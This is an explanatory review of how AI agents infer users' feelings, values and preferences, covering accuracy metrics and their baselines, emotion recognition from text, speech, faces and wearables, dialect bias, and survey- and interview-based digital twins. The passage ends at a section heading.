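# Emotional and values maps of users: how accurate they are, when an agent can act on them, and what errors cost

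## What a map of a user's feelings and values is, and how its accuracy is scored

A user map is a stored, updatable record of what an AI system infers about one person's feelings, values and preferences. Language-model agents now book travel, buy goods, negotiate and answer messages for people, and each of these jobs depends at some point on what the person would have chosen or how they feel. Most of the definitions used in user maps come from psychology, and most of the tests of their accuracy come from survey research and machine learning.

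Suppose an agent is planning a four-day trip for a woman who has given it a city, dates, a budget and a minimum restaurant rating of 3.8. She hasn't said whether she minds an early flight, or what she would give up for a quieter hotel. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiments on simulated travellers like her, whose preferences are hidden from the agent. She may gladly eat somewhere with a lower rating if the meal costs less than half as much, but she can't say in advance how much lower she would go, because that depends on the restaurants on offer. An agent that takes the 3.8 literally never considers those places. Across 88 travel requests, a literal reading let in less than 1% of what the traveller would have accepted, with each plan weighted by how strongly the traveller felt about it. Relying on simulated travellers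 is a weakness, but when 20 human participants chose between plans for travellers described to them, most sided with the simulation in 11 of 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other.

A traveller already knows some of what her request leaves out. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) uses "implicit preferences" to mean things a user knows but an assistant can learn only by drawing them out. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents simulated travellers who only hint at such preferences, for instance by mentioning a tightly packed schedule when they want a direct flight. Models from mid-2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, gave answers that fitted everything the user wanted about 20% of the time on average. The restaurant trade-off is harder because the traveller has no answer until she sees a menu and a price. Before then, the map can at best contain a prediction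 of how she will react.

### The parts of the map

The emotional map is the part of a user map that covers current feelings and recurring emotional patterns. Researchers often place a feeling on two scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and activation (also called arousal), from calm to excited. These scales don't show whether the feeling is an emotion or a mood. *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion* (Lane, 2026), a review of work on sport and other high-pressure settings, separates the two by how long they last and what the person attributes them to. An emotion is short, fairly intense and tied to an event the person can identify, while a mood lasts longer, is usually milder and has no single clear cause. The review draws on an earlier study that compared more than 100 academic definitions with written answers from 106 people and found that both distinguished mood from emotion in roughly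 the same way.

Intensity doesn't reliably distinguish a mood from an emotion. Lane gives the example of an athlete who has been irritable for some time from accumulated fatigue and then flares up at a referee's decision. Both feelings can be equally strong. He argues that people who confuse the two choose the wrong remedy, though his paper is a conceptual review that mostly proposes this rather than demonstrating it. An agent could easily make the same mistake when mapping a user's feelings. An angry message about a cancelled train is weak evidence for how to plan next month's holiday, but three weeks of low mood might be a reason to include fewer hotel changes.

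It takes many observations to establish a lasting emotional pattern. Psychologists collect them by experience sampling, in which people report how they feel repeatedly during daily life. *Measuring affect dynamics* lists the usual ways to summarize these reports: trait affect (the person's average), variability (the spread around that average), instability (the size of the jumps from one report to the next) and inertia (how far a feeling carries over into the next report). Two people with the same average can differ on the other three measures, although researchers still dispute how much some of those measures add.

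The values map is the part of a user map that covers lasting priorities and the preferences that follow from them. Schwartz (2022), whose theory of values is the most widely used, describes a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations and that each person ranks against other values. His theory has ten values, among them security, achievement, benevolence and self-direction, and arranges them in a circle with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. For example, openness to change is opposite conservation, and the pursuit of one's own success is opposite concern for others. *One and the same?*, a comparison of values with economic preferences, describes a later version that divides the circle into 19 values.

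A preference is a standing taste for one kind of option over another, such as large hotels over rented rooms, and is narrower than a value. A momentary wish is narrower still. Someone who ranks security highly and usually prefers large hotels may want to sleep on a friend's sofa one night, and an agent that revises its record of her values because of that night makes the map less accurate. Inferring a value from a preference is also risky. A traveller who takes the train may care about the climate or may be afraid of flying, and a map that records the wrong reason can mispredict her choice between a ferry and a plane. Asking her may not settle the reason, since Schwartz holds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions and notice them mainly when two of them conflict.

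### Why people want such maps

Part of the demand for such maps comes from an old argument in economics. Ronald Coase held that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal without a regulator if bargaining were cheap and easy, which it seldom is. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes that personal AI agents could make bargaining cheap and easy. Krier leads the Frontier Policy Development team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma posts a price for diesel trucks that enter the street, and a truck's agent either pays or picks another route. Such an agent would need a very detailed record of its user's preferences, for example that the user tolerates loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or would share a car only if the detour added less than ten minutes. Krier calls this record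 a "cognitive profile" and wants the user to have complete privacy and control over it.

The prices in this scheme depend on how accurate the profile is. If it understates how much the parent minds the fumes, the family sells its clean air too cheaply. Krier calls designing an agent aligned to its user, and producing evidence that it is aligned, "the hardest part". He does not think the problem needs a perfect solution, because he expects people to abandon agents that serve them badly. That seems right for errors that users notice. But a user whose agent turned down a deal she would have liked may never learn that the deal existed, so competition between agents cannot replace measuring how accurate the profiles are.

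In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) similarly describes agents as "faithful representatives" that keep adjusting to their users' preferences while negotiating for them.

CIP, the Collective Intelligence Project, sees the same need for a different reason. When many agents work together, a small misreading of the first instruction can grow with every exchange, and feedback from the user at the end comes too late. CIP proposes a "representative agent", a model of the person that sits inside the system and evaluates what the other agents do. It would cover the person's preferences (near-term likes and dislikes), goals (what they are trying to achieve in a given context) and values (the principles to respect along the way). CIP expects it to work better on some questions than on others. A person's choice of electric car may depend only on price and battery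 range, but their view of the climate law that subsidises the car involves many more priorities, and the agent could get any of them wrong. The agent would also need a rule for when to act alone and when to consult the user.

CIP suggests that an agent passes the test if the person can't tell its decisions from those they would have made themselves. The evaluations it describes so far only measure how well a language model predicts groups. They give the model a demographic profile and compare its predictions with survey answers from people in 70 countries. A model could do well on these evaluations and still be of little help to an agent that acts for one member of a group.

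### How the scores work

An accuracy figure measures how closely a map matches a separate measure of the person's feelings or values. For values and preferences, that measure is nearly always self-report, the person's own statement of what they feel, value or prefer. Studies of emotion often use an observer label instead, which is another person's or a model's judgement of what someone feels. Self-reports and observer labels can disagree, so each accuracy figure should be reported with the measure it is based on.

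Digital twins are language models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. They are most often scored on individual-level accuracy. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) divides the average gap between predicted and real answers by the width of the answer scale, then subtracts the result from one. A scale from 1 to 7 is six points wide, so a prediction of 6 for someone who answers 5 scores 0.833.

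If five users answer 4, 5, 5, 6 and 5 on that scale and a map predicts 5 for all of them, it misses two users by one point each. The average gap is 0.4 points, or 0.067 of the scale, so the map's accuracy is 0.933 even though it contains nothing specific to any of the five.

Answers to most questions bunch together, so a guess near the middle of the bunch is never far from anyone's answer. Even random answers scored 0.629 on average over the outcomes that Peng and colleagues tested. Some studies use a stricter measure that counts only exact matches, but uninformed guesses can still score well. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Random guessing got 35% right, and always choosing the most common answer got 59.3%. A baseline can also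 use a little information about the person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with a simple lookup by demographic group, and none of the models predicted individual answers better than the lookup. An accuracy of 0.93, or of 60%, therefore means little without the score that a map with no personal information would get on the same questions.

Correlation across people measures, for one question at a time, whether the people with higher predictions also gave higher answers. It runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. It is undefined for the constant map, whose predictions do not vary, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0. Some studies instead correlate predictions and answers across many questions for a single person. That correlation tends to be much higher, since it can be high just because the map reflects which statements nearly everybody agrees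 with. Alongside accuracy and correlation, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the real answers, which is zero for the constant map.

Correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. A system that reads every speaker as calmer than they are, by the same amount, can still correlate perfectly with the true values. Research on emotion in speech therefore often uses the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which reaches 1 only when predictions and true values match exactly. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) defines the CCC as twice the product of the correlation and the two standard deviations, divided by the sum of the two variances and the squared difference between the two means. *The Many-to-Many Mapping* (2019) separates the CCC's penalty into one part for a shift in the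 average and another for a difference in spread.

Labels such as "angry" or "sad" don't lie on a scale, so the usual score for them is Cohen's kappa. It is calculated by taking the share of cases on which two raters agree, subtracting the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, and dividing the result by one minus that chance share. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes kappa as the agreement left after chance agreement is removed. A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative value means it is worse.

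The table applies these scores to the same five users. It compares the constant map with a map that ranks the users correctly but scores each one point too low, predicting 3, 4, 4, 5 and 4.

| Score | 5 for everyone | One point too low for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Individual-level accuracy | 0.933 | 0.833 |
| Exact matches | 60% | 0% |
| Correlation across people | undefined, counted as 0 | 1 |
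| CCC | 0 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | −0.32 |

The map that reads too low is much more useful than the constant map, because adding one point to each of its predictions makes it perfect, and no such correction would help the constant map. Yet the constant map scores better on accuracy, exact matches and basic kappa, which treats a miss by one point the same as a miss by six. Which score an agent should use depends on its task. An agent that has to name the most its user would pay needs to get the amount right, because estimates that correlate highly with her true limits can still be far enough off to lose her money.

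F1 suits tasks in which a system has to find a set of things. Suppose the traveller has twelve concerns, and a map lists ten, of which six are right. Precision, the share of the list that is right, is 0.6. Recall, the share of her concerns that made the list, is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum), which here is 0.55. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a system that includes everything scores poorly when few of the items are right. When Zhang and colleagues dropped every stated preference and admitted all possible trips, recall was 100% and precision 0.5%. The ordinary average of those is about 50%, but F1 was below 1%. An F1 score also needs a baseline for comparison. If 60% of a person's messages are sad, a program that labels all of them sad has an F1 of 0.75 for sadness.

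People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again later. Test-retest consistency measures how closely their two sets of answers match. Many studies divide a map's accuracy by this figure, because a map shouldn't have to match a person's answers better than the person does. This is reasonable, but the resulting ratio can make a map look better than it is. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) gives an example from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset on some 2,000 Americans. The participants' own retest accuracy was 81.63 out of 100. Their language-model twins scored 72.65, or 89.0% of that, while giving everyone the average answer to each question scored higher, at 75.56, or 92.6%.

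On a scale where that baseline is 0 and the retest figure is 1, the twins score about −0.48. The averages have an advantage, though, because they come from other people's answers to the same questions, which an agent wouldn't have for a new question. The quotient can also exceed 100%. If three of the five users above had each moved by one point when asked again, their retest accuracy would be 0.9, and the constant map's accuracy would be 104% of that.

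The Brier score applies when a map attaches a probability to each claim, as General User Models do. It is the average, over all claims, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A claim at 80% that the traveller will accept an early flight scores 0.04 if she accepts and 0.64 if she refuses. This measure also has a baseline for knowing only the average, which *PredictaBoard* (2025) gives as the base rate times one minus the base rate. If 60% of travellers accept early flights, a forecast of 60% for each of them scores 0.24, and if 90% accept, a forecast of 90% scores 0.09. The second score is much better, although the forecaster knows nothing more about any individual traveller. To account for this, Park and colleagues also report a Brier skill score, which compares the result with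 the spread of answers in the whole sample.

A low Brier score also does not prove that forecasts are calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove right (*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, 2025). Even calibrated forecasts may not distinguish one user from another. The flat forecast of 90% is perfectly calibrated, since nine in ten travellers accept the early flight, but it does not help an agent about to book that flight tell whether this traveller would refuse.

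## Reading feelings from text, voice, face and body

An emotional map starts from signals such as written words, tone of voice, facial movements or pulse. Emotion-recognition software turns these into a label such as "angry" or into scores for valence and activation. Published accuracy figures range from chance level to 99%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted as the right answer.

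### From a signal to a score

Suppose the traveller dictates a message to her agent: "Great, they've cancelled it again." A text model splits the message into words and word fragments and represents each one as a list of numbers. A neural network then adjusts each list, layer by layer, based on the lists around it, so "great" gets different numbers beside "cancelled again" than beside "breakfast". A small output layer converts the result into one score per emotion, or into one number for valence and one for activation.

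A voice model applies the same procedure to short slices of sound, where pitch, loudness and pace carry information that a transcript loses. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) average the numbers over a whole recording and pass the averages to two output layers, one for each scale. A general-purpose language model needs no special output layer because it receives the message with a list of allowed emotions and generates its choice as text.

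Facial software finds the face in each frame of a video, tracks the movement of the brows, eyelids and mouth, and matches the pattern to an emotion. Systems that read the body often use the pulse and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cuts these two signals into segments, removes the noise and computes summary features. It rescales each person's features to that person's own range, because bodies differ, and a classifier then sorts each segment into high or low activation and pleasant or unpleasant valence. A new user would have to wear the device for a while before the system could compute her range.

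All these programs learn from examples labelled with an answer. Training repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring its output closer to those labels, so what the output means depends on where the labels came from. Asking people what they feel takes time and money, so most large collections use labels from observers, often paid strangers. If the traveller is afraid of missing her sister's wedding but sounds annoyed, the observers write "annoyed", and training pushes the program towards "annoyed" for everyone who sounds like her. Adding observers cancels out their individual quirks but not the mistakes they share, so a program could reproduce the labels perfectly and still be wrong about what she feels.

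Research on pulse and skin signals often takes its emotion labels from the stimulus, so everyone who watches a sad film clip is labeled sad. In *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning* (2026), one author wore a chest strap and watched four clips, each meant to produce a different combination of valence and activation. The author's own ratings didn't always match the intended combination.

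### Felt and perceived emotion in speech

El-Tawil and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained on observers' labels but tested on what speakers say they felt. They trained on MSP-Podcast, 237 hours of unacted podcast speech from 2,172 speakers, divided into about 152,000 short segments that observers had rated. They tested on MuSE and IEMOCAP, the only audio collections they knew of in which speakers had rated themselves on valence and activation. MuSE holds 273 unacted monologues of about two minutes each, and speakers rated their feelings straight after each one. IEMOCAP holds acted conversations, and its speakers later watched their own recordings and then rated themselves for 2,411 segments of a few seconds each.

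WavLM was trained on audio from the podcasts, and Longformer and ModernBERT were trained on the transcripts. A second version of each was trained further on the IEMOCAP self-reports. Two general-purpose language models from 2025, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-32B, used transcripts and had no training for the task.

The table gives the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for each comparison. The model in each case is the podcast-trained one that best matched the observers, which was ModernBERT for valence on MuSE and WavLM in all other cases.

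| Recordings and scale | Observers against speakers | Model against observers | Same model against speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, activation | −0.18 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| IEMOCAP, activation | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The model's readings of activation in unacted speech had almost no relation to what speakers reported. The best set-up, a Longformer with the extra training on self-reports, reached only 0.13 on whole monologues. Readings of valence matched the speakers' reports better, with most set-ups near 0.3 and the best at about 0.35.

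The observers' own disagreement with the speakers explains much of this. Averaged over a monologue, the observers' ratings agreed with the speakers' at 0.35 for valence and −0.18 for activation, so a model that copied the observers perfectly would have gotten the same scores. The best models already matched the speakers on valence about as well as the observers did, so imitating observers better would gain almost nothing there. For activation, it would make agreement with the speakers worse.

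The drop on IEMOCAP was much smaller. El-Tawil and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the self-reports, since IEMOCAP speakers rated themselves after watching a video and so had seen what an observer sees. They may have been judging partly how they came across. Acting probably helps too, because actors try to make a feeling easy to recognize. An agent listening to its user faces conditions closer to those in MuSE, and training on acted speech may not prepare it for them. After the extra training on IEMOCAP self-reports, WavLM's valence score on MuSE fell from 0.26 to 0.04.

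The most encouraging result is that gpt-oss-20B predicted valence much better when people talked about something personally significant. The team had the model score each sample from 1 to 5 for its significance to the speaker, using criteria such as whether the content was real or hypothetical. On MuSE, its valence predictions reached a CCC of 0.8 at level 5 and 0.49 at level 4, but about zero at levels 1 and 2. On IEMOCAP, they reached 0.7 at level 5 and 0.65 at level 4, but about 0.25 at levels 1 and 2. The paper gives the range for significant content as 0.6 to 0.8, which is a little high given the 0.49 on MuSE.

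The same language model chose the significant samples and made the best predictions on them. It may have given high scores to passages in which speakers say outright how they feel, where valence is easy to predict anyway. The researchers checked a random tenth of the significance scores for obvious errors and left expert ratings to future work. The scores hardly correlated with valence (0.01 on MuSE and −0.14 on IEMOCAP), which is evidence that significance isn't just strong feeling. If the result holds up with independent ratings, it would be very useful, because an agent could compute the score from a transcript before deciding how much weight to give its reading of the speaker's feelings. For example, it would give more weight to its reading of a complaint about missing a wedding than to its reading of a remark about rail policy.

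### What readers and models miss in written messages

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions people said their own social media posts expressed with the labels human readers and language models gave those posts. The study collected 729 posts from 123 people in the United States, who marked every emotion they believed each post expressed, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six readers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models did the same task: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

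The language models' majority vote reached an F1 of 0.40, against 0.32 for readers who resembled the author and 0.28 for readers who didn't. The models and the readers who resembled the author both had a precision of 0.38, so on average well over half of the labels they assigned were wrong. The models scored higher because they found more of the emotions the authors had marked, with a recall of 0.50 against 0.29 for those readers. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

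Many of the posts that both groups misread had few emotional cues in the text. One author introduced a pet dove with a smiley and a single line about its breed, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Other posts were Reddit replies that made little sense without the rest of the thread. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts that looked emotional to everyone else.

These models all date from around 2024, and newer ones might do better. A later test suggests that the models aren't the only limit. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, gathered 7,200 posts with images from 1,101 authors in the UK and Ireland, who labelled their own posts. A total of 959 readers, three per post, also tried to name the emotion the author had expressed in 1,440 of these posts. With six emotions to choose from, random guessing would score an F1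 of roughly 0.17. Individual readers scored 0.47 and a majority vote of readers 0.48. A small model trained on the other authors' own labels scored 0.51, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small language model that also handles images, scored 0.49 without that training.

The trained model learned from self-reports, so the bias of observer labels can't explain its errors. The posts leave out information about the events behind them. The model's F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.60 when Bagdon and colleagues replaced the post's text with the author's private description of the event. Readers depended just as heavily on knowing the event. They scored 0.61 in the quarter of cases where their guess about what had happened was closest to the author's account, and 0.34 in the quarter where it was furthest. An agent that handles the traveller's bookings already has a record of the cancelled train, which is information these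 readers lacked. Adding images barely helped, and the model scored about as well with pictures taken from other people's posts.

Readers also agreed with one another (0.57) more than with the author (0.47), and their guesses about the event were closer to each other's than to the truth. A majority vote cannot remove mistakes that readers share, which explains why voting raised their score by only 0.01. Agreement among annotators therefore doesn't show that they are accurate.

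Both tests scored answers against the emotion an author meant to express, which can differ from the emotion the author felt. In about a tenth of the later posts, the main emotion felt during the event wasn't the main one expressed. On those posts, F1 fell by 0.25 for readers and 0.21 for the model, even though the target was still the expressed emotion. Authors tended to leave out negative feelings and rarely added new ones. A user does the same when she writes politely to her agent about something that upset her.

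Bagdon and colleagues tested only one language model, a small one, so their result doesn't settle how well the strongest models of 2026 would do. I'd guess those models would be somewhat better at interpreting wording and context, but not much better where the text omits the event.

### Self-report as the standard

All these scores treat the writer's own label as correct. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The researchers collected nearly 34,000 Reddit posts in which people name a feeling in phrases such as "I feel scared", hid the emotion words, which covered 251 emotions, and had 14 language models fill the gaps. Given four similar posts as examples, GPT-4o produced the writer's exact word 36% of the time. It scored 44% when two words counted as equal if they had the same profile across eight basic emotions and two kinds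 of sentiment.

Three experts on emotion then compared GPT-4o's word with the author's for 213 posts where the two words had different profiles. They chose the word that fitted each post better, without knowing which was which. A majority preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89, and found both equally good for 5. There was no majority for the other 22. The experts often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.21.

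This result shows that a trained reader can find the model's answers as convincing as the truth, which is a reason to distrust any evaluation that asks readers whether an inferred feeling seems right. It doesn't show that the model identified the authors' feelings better than the authors did. The experts had only the text, so their choices are also observer labels. An expert who thinks "anxious" fits a post better than "restless" has learned nothing new about the author, who felt restless.

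It also shows that a single word is a weak standard. People pick emotion words quickly, and several may fit. The experts often preferred the model's words because they were more specific, and the posters' words because they fit the rest of the post. GPT-4o and the other strong models overused a few words, such as "anxious", "grateful" and "overwhelmed", where people wrote "restless", "thankful" or "stressed". So some of the 64% of misses on the exact word are differences in vocabulary that would hardly matter to an agent. Self-report is still the best standard for what someone felt, because nobody else has access to the feeling, but it works better on a coarse scale or over several reports than as one exact word. If the traveller writes that she is restless, her map should keep that word, even if a model would have chosen a different one.

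### Faces

Researchers dispute how much a facial movement reveals about emotion. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions of the same emotion vary a great deal across cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. The same movement can also accompany different states. A scowl may mean concentration, so software that detects scowls perfectly can still be wrong about whether someone is angry.

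Defenders of expression reading reply that expressions are more regular than this suggests. Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to find 16 types of facial expression in six million online videos from 144 countries. Each type tended to appear in particular contexts, and 70% of those associations held across 12 world regions. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary. But the people in the videos never reported what they felt, and a real pattern across millions of clips can still be too weak to identify what one user feels at a given moment.

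Tests against self-report are more relevant to a user map. *egoEMOTION* (2025) used glasses that record eye-tracking video, pulse and movement, and tested on people whose data the model had not seen. Combining the signals from the glasses gave an F1 of 0.78 for activation (high or low) and 0.76 for valence, against random baselines of 0.64 and 0.55. The glasses' motion sensor alone reached 0.75 for valence. The participants were doing different real-world tasks, so the sensor may have picked up the task rather than the feeling. If everyone enjoys one activity and dislikes another, a model can score well by recognising the activity, but that wouldn't help an agent whose user hates what most people enjoy.

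### Pulse, skin and movement

Accuracy on new people matters most for a wearable, because people's bodies respond to emotion differently. *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (2025) notes that performance often drops sharply when researchers test on people outside the training data, and that models fitted to one person tend to do better. In *egoEMOTION*, heart, skin and breathing sensors together scored 0.76 for activation and 0.69 for valence on new people. These scores are about a third of the way from the random baselines to a perfect score.

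Some results are far worse. The heart-signal model in *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning* identified the right one of four emotional states in 24% of cases for new people, where guessing would give about 25%. It distinguished pleasant from unpleasant states 53% of the time. That figure was 75% in a live trial, but the trial tested only one person, who was also an author, on four clips.

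Hagos, Aryal and Burge (2026) report far better results in *From Stress to Affect*, with 92% accuracy for activation and 90% for valence. They used EmoWear, a dataset of 48 people who rated short video clips while wearing a wristband and a chest sensor, and they too tested on people outside the training data. On the same dataset, Singh and colleagues' best F1 scores were 0.67 and 0.78. The two teams report different measures, but this alone is unlikely to explain the gap because Hagos and colleagues balanced their high and low labels. Part of the gap may come from the extra sensors, since Hagos and colleagues had heart, breathing and movement signals from the chest and wrist, while Singh and colleagues used only pulse and skin conductance. An agent's designer would be unwise to plan around the higher figures until someone reproduces them.

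Hagos and colleagues reached the highest score, 99%, on WESAD, a dataset of 15 people who rested, watched comedy clips or went through a standard stress test. The labels come from the experimental schedule rather than from people's accounts of their own feelings, so the score measures how well the program could tell which part of the experiment someone was in.

Singh and colleagues examined 19 such datasets and found that this choice of label affected the scores. When tested on self-reports, models trained on stimulus labels scored at best 0.63, while models trained on expert annotations reached 0.76, perhaps because the experts had drawn on self-reports as well as behaviour. Scores also varied widely between datasets. The best valence score was 0.98 on WESAD but 0.40 on a study of anxiety in public speaking.

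Feelings are harder to read in daily life than in a laboratory. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji et al., 2025) compared smartwatch readings with the self-reports of nearly 800 students, who wore a Garmin watch for three months and answered questions four times a day (Athletech News, *Smartwatch stress scores rarely match reality, researchers say*). The watches tracked sleep well, but their readings correlated only weakly with reported stress and fatigue (University of Marburg, *New publication about EMA*). One of the researchers, quoted by Leiden University (2025), rejects the habit of calling such data "objective".

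The likely reason is that a racing heart shows activation but gives little indication of whether the feeling is pleasant, so stress and happy excitement can look the same in data from the wrist. A scoping review, *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, describes one study in which Garmin's stress score rose with intense and moderately intense positive moods but had no association with highly activated negative ones. In another study, heart rate alone tracked reported stress better than the stress score did. Heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, tends to fall when people feel more stressed, but *Assessing Minority Stress and Physiological Response Through Ecological Momentary Assessment and Sensors* notes that the effect in daily life is often small. An agent could learn from a watch that the traveller slept badly before her trip, but not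 whether her pulse rose at the station because of dread or because she saw her sister.

### Whose feelings the software gets wrong

Average scores hide differences between groups of users. Human readers in the study by Li and colleagues had a small but statistically significant advantage when they shared the author's age group, gender and race. The study had too few people in each group to separate the effect of race from that of age or gender.

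Singh and colleagues trained models on body signals from one gender and tested them on the other. Activation scores stayed between about 0.50 and 0.56 whether or not the gender changed. Valence scores were higher when it changed (0.69 to 0.71) than when it stayed the same (0.47 to 0.55), and a comparison of people under and over 25 showed a similar pattern. It would be strange for a model to do better on a group it wasn't trained on, and the higher scores came from fine-tuned versions of a pretrained model, so the pattern may reflect the models more than the people.

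The clearest measured gap is between dialects. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion software on African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. They selected 875 tweets for labelling from 2.7 million posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014. Half of the 875 had many features of AAVE, and three African American speakers of the dialect set the standard for that half. Among tweets with no anger by this standard, SpanEmo, a widely used text model, found anger in 25% of those in General American English and 60% of those in AAVE. The false-anger rate for GPT-based models was also more than twice as high on AAVE tweets.

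Profanity seems to be part of the cause. Labels from the software and from annotators outside the group followed the dialect's profane features more closely than AAVE speakers' labels did. Words used for emphasis or banter among friends counted as hostility. Across Los Angeles, the software also found more anger in tweets from neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents (correlation 0.27).

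These error rates are still measured against labels from a group of three observers, and none of the writers said what they felt, so the true rates could be higher or lower. The direction of the gap is harder to dismiss because it matches a stereotype that Dorn and colleagues trace through earlier research on how white Americans misread Black Americans' expressions.

In a stored map, this kind of error does more damage over time. If the figures for tweets also held for private messages, 100 messages without anger would add about 60 false entries for anger to an AAVE speaker's map, compared with 25 for a speaker of General American English. More messages wouldn't correct this, because the errors all overstate anger, and the map would describe her as an angry person with growing confidence. Comparing each message with the user's usual score would remove some of the bias, but the program would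 still struggle to tell her angry messages from her ordinary ones.

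## Predicting a person's answers and choices from questionnaires and interviews

An agent can learn little from a user's tone of voice or pulse about which of two hotels she would choose. To build a values map, researchers usually ask a person many questions and have a language model predict her answers to others. The resulting digital twin can answer questions she was never asked, which an agent needs when it faces an unfamiliar choice. Much of the evidence comes from teams at Stanford and Columbia, who have drawn very different conclusions from similar scores.

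### How researchers build and test a twin

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 American adults online. Over three rounds, participants answered 500 questions, more than half of them from personality tests. Other questions tested reasoning and financial knowledge, measured attitudes to risk and delay, or repeated well-known experiments on biased judgement. In a pricing task, participants decided whether to buy each of 40 products at a random price.

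The researchers set aside the 88 questions on biased judgement and prices as the test. They turned each person's remaining answers into one long text that listed every question, its options and the person's answer. The prompt combined this text with a test question and an instruction to answer as that person would. Every twin used the same model and differed only in this text. A program then compared the twin's answer with the person's and computed individual-level accuracy. Two weeks after the third round began, participants started answering the 88 questions again, which gave the test-retest figure.

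Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 Americans from interviews as well as surveys. An AI interviewer asked each person aloud about their life story and their views on current issues, and improvised follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They also completed the General Social Survey and a personality test, and played five games for real money. The prompt never contained the answer the twin had to predict, and when the twin had to predict a personality trait, the team removed every question about that trait. The team also dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview script.

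Even so, people stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions during their interviews, usually while talking about something else. The interviews gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being enrolled in school probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

### The favourable results

*AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the first version of these twins. The twins matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* cites this ratio as 0.83 with interviews alone, 0.86 with surveys added and 0.66 on the economic games.

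Park and colleagues have since replaced GPT-4o, which they used in their earlier analysis, with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the share of General Social Survey answers predicted exactly. The last column rescales this share so that 0 is the result of always choosing the most common answer (59.3%) and 100 is the rate at which people matched their own answers when retested (79.5%). The bottom row is for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that the team trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

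| Information about the person | Exact matches | Position between the two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 2 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67 |
| Interview and survey answers, with training | 75.2% | 79 |

Demographics barely improve on guessing the most common answer, while the interview and surveys together close two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and a person's own consistency. This is strong evidence that a map can contain real information about an individual. Some caution is still needed because three of the researchers, including Park, later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and made the revisions after founding it. Other researchers also can't access the interviews, for privacy reasons, although they can request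 the survey answers and the twins' answers.

The twins did much worse on the economic games. In one, the dictator game, a participant decides how much of a sum to give to someone who has no say. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for twins with interviews and surveys, 0.27 for twins with only demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own retest error was 0.21, and their choices in the two rounds correlated at 0.90, so unstable behaviour doesn't explain the failure. The 0.66 from the first version was a correlation, not the share of choices the twins got right.

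Toubia and colleagues' twins reached an accuracy of 71.72%, about 88% of the retest accuracy of 81.72%. Random answers scored 59.17%. But *Item-Mean Surrogates* found that predicting the average answer for everyone beat twins built on this dataset. In the pricing task, which is the part closest to an agent's work, the twins' demand curve didn't slope down from a price of zero, where demand should be highest.

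### The Columbia mega-study

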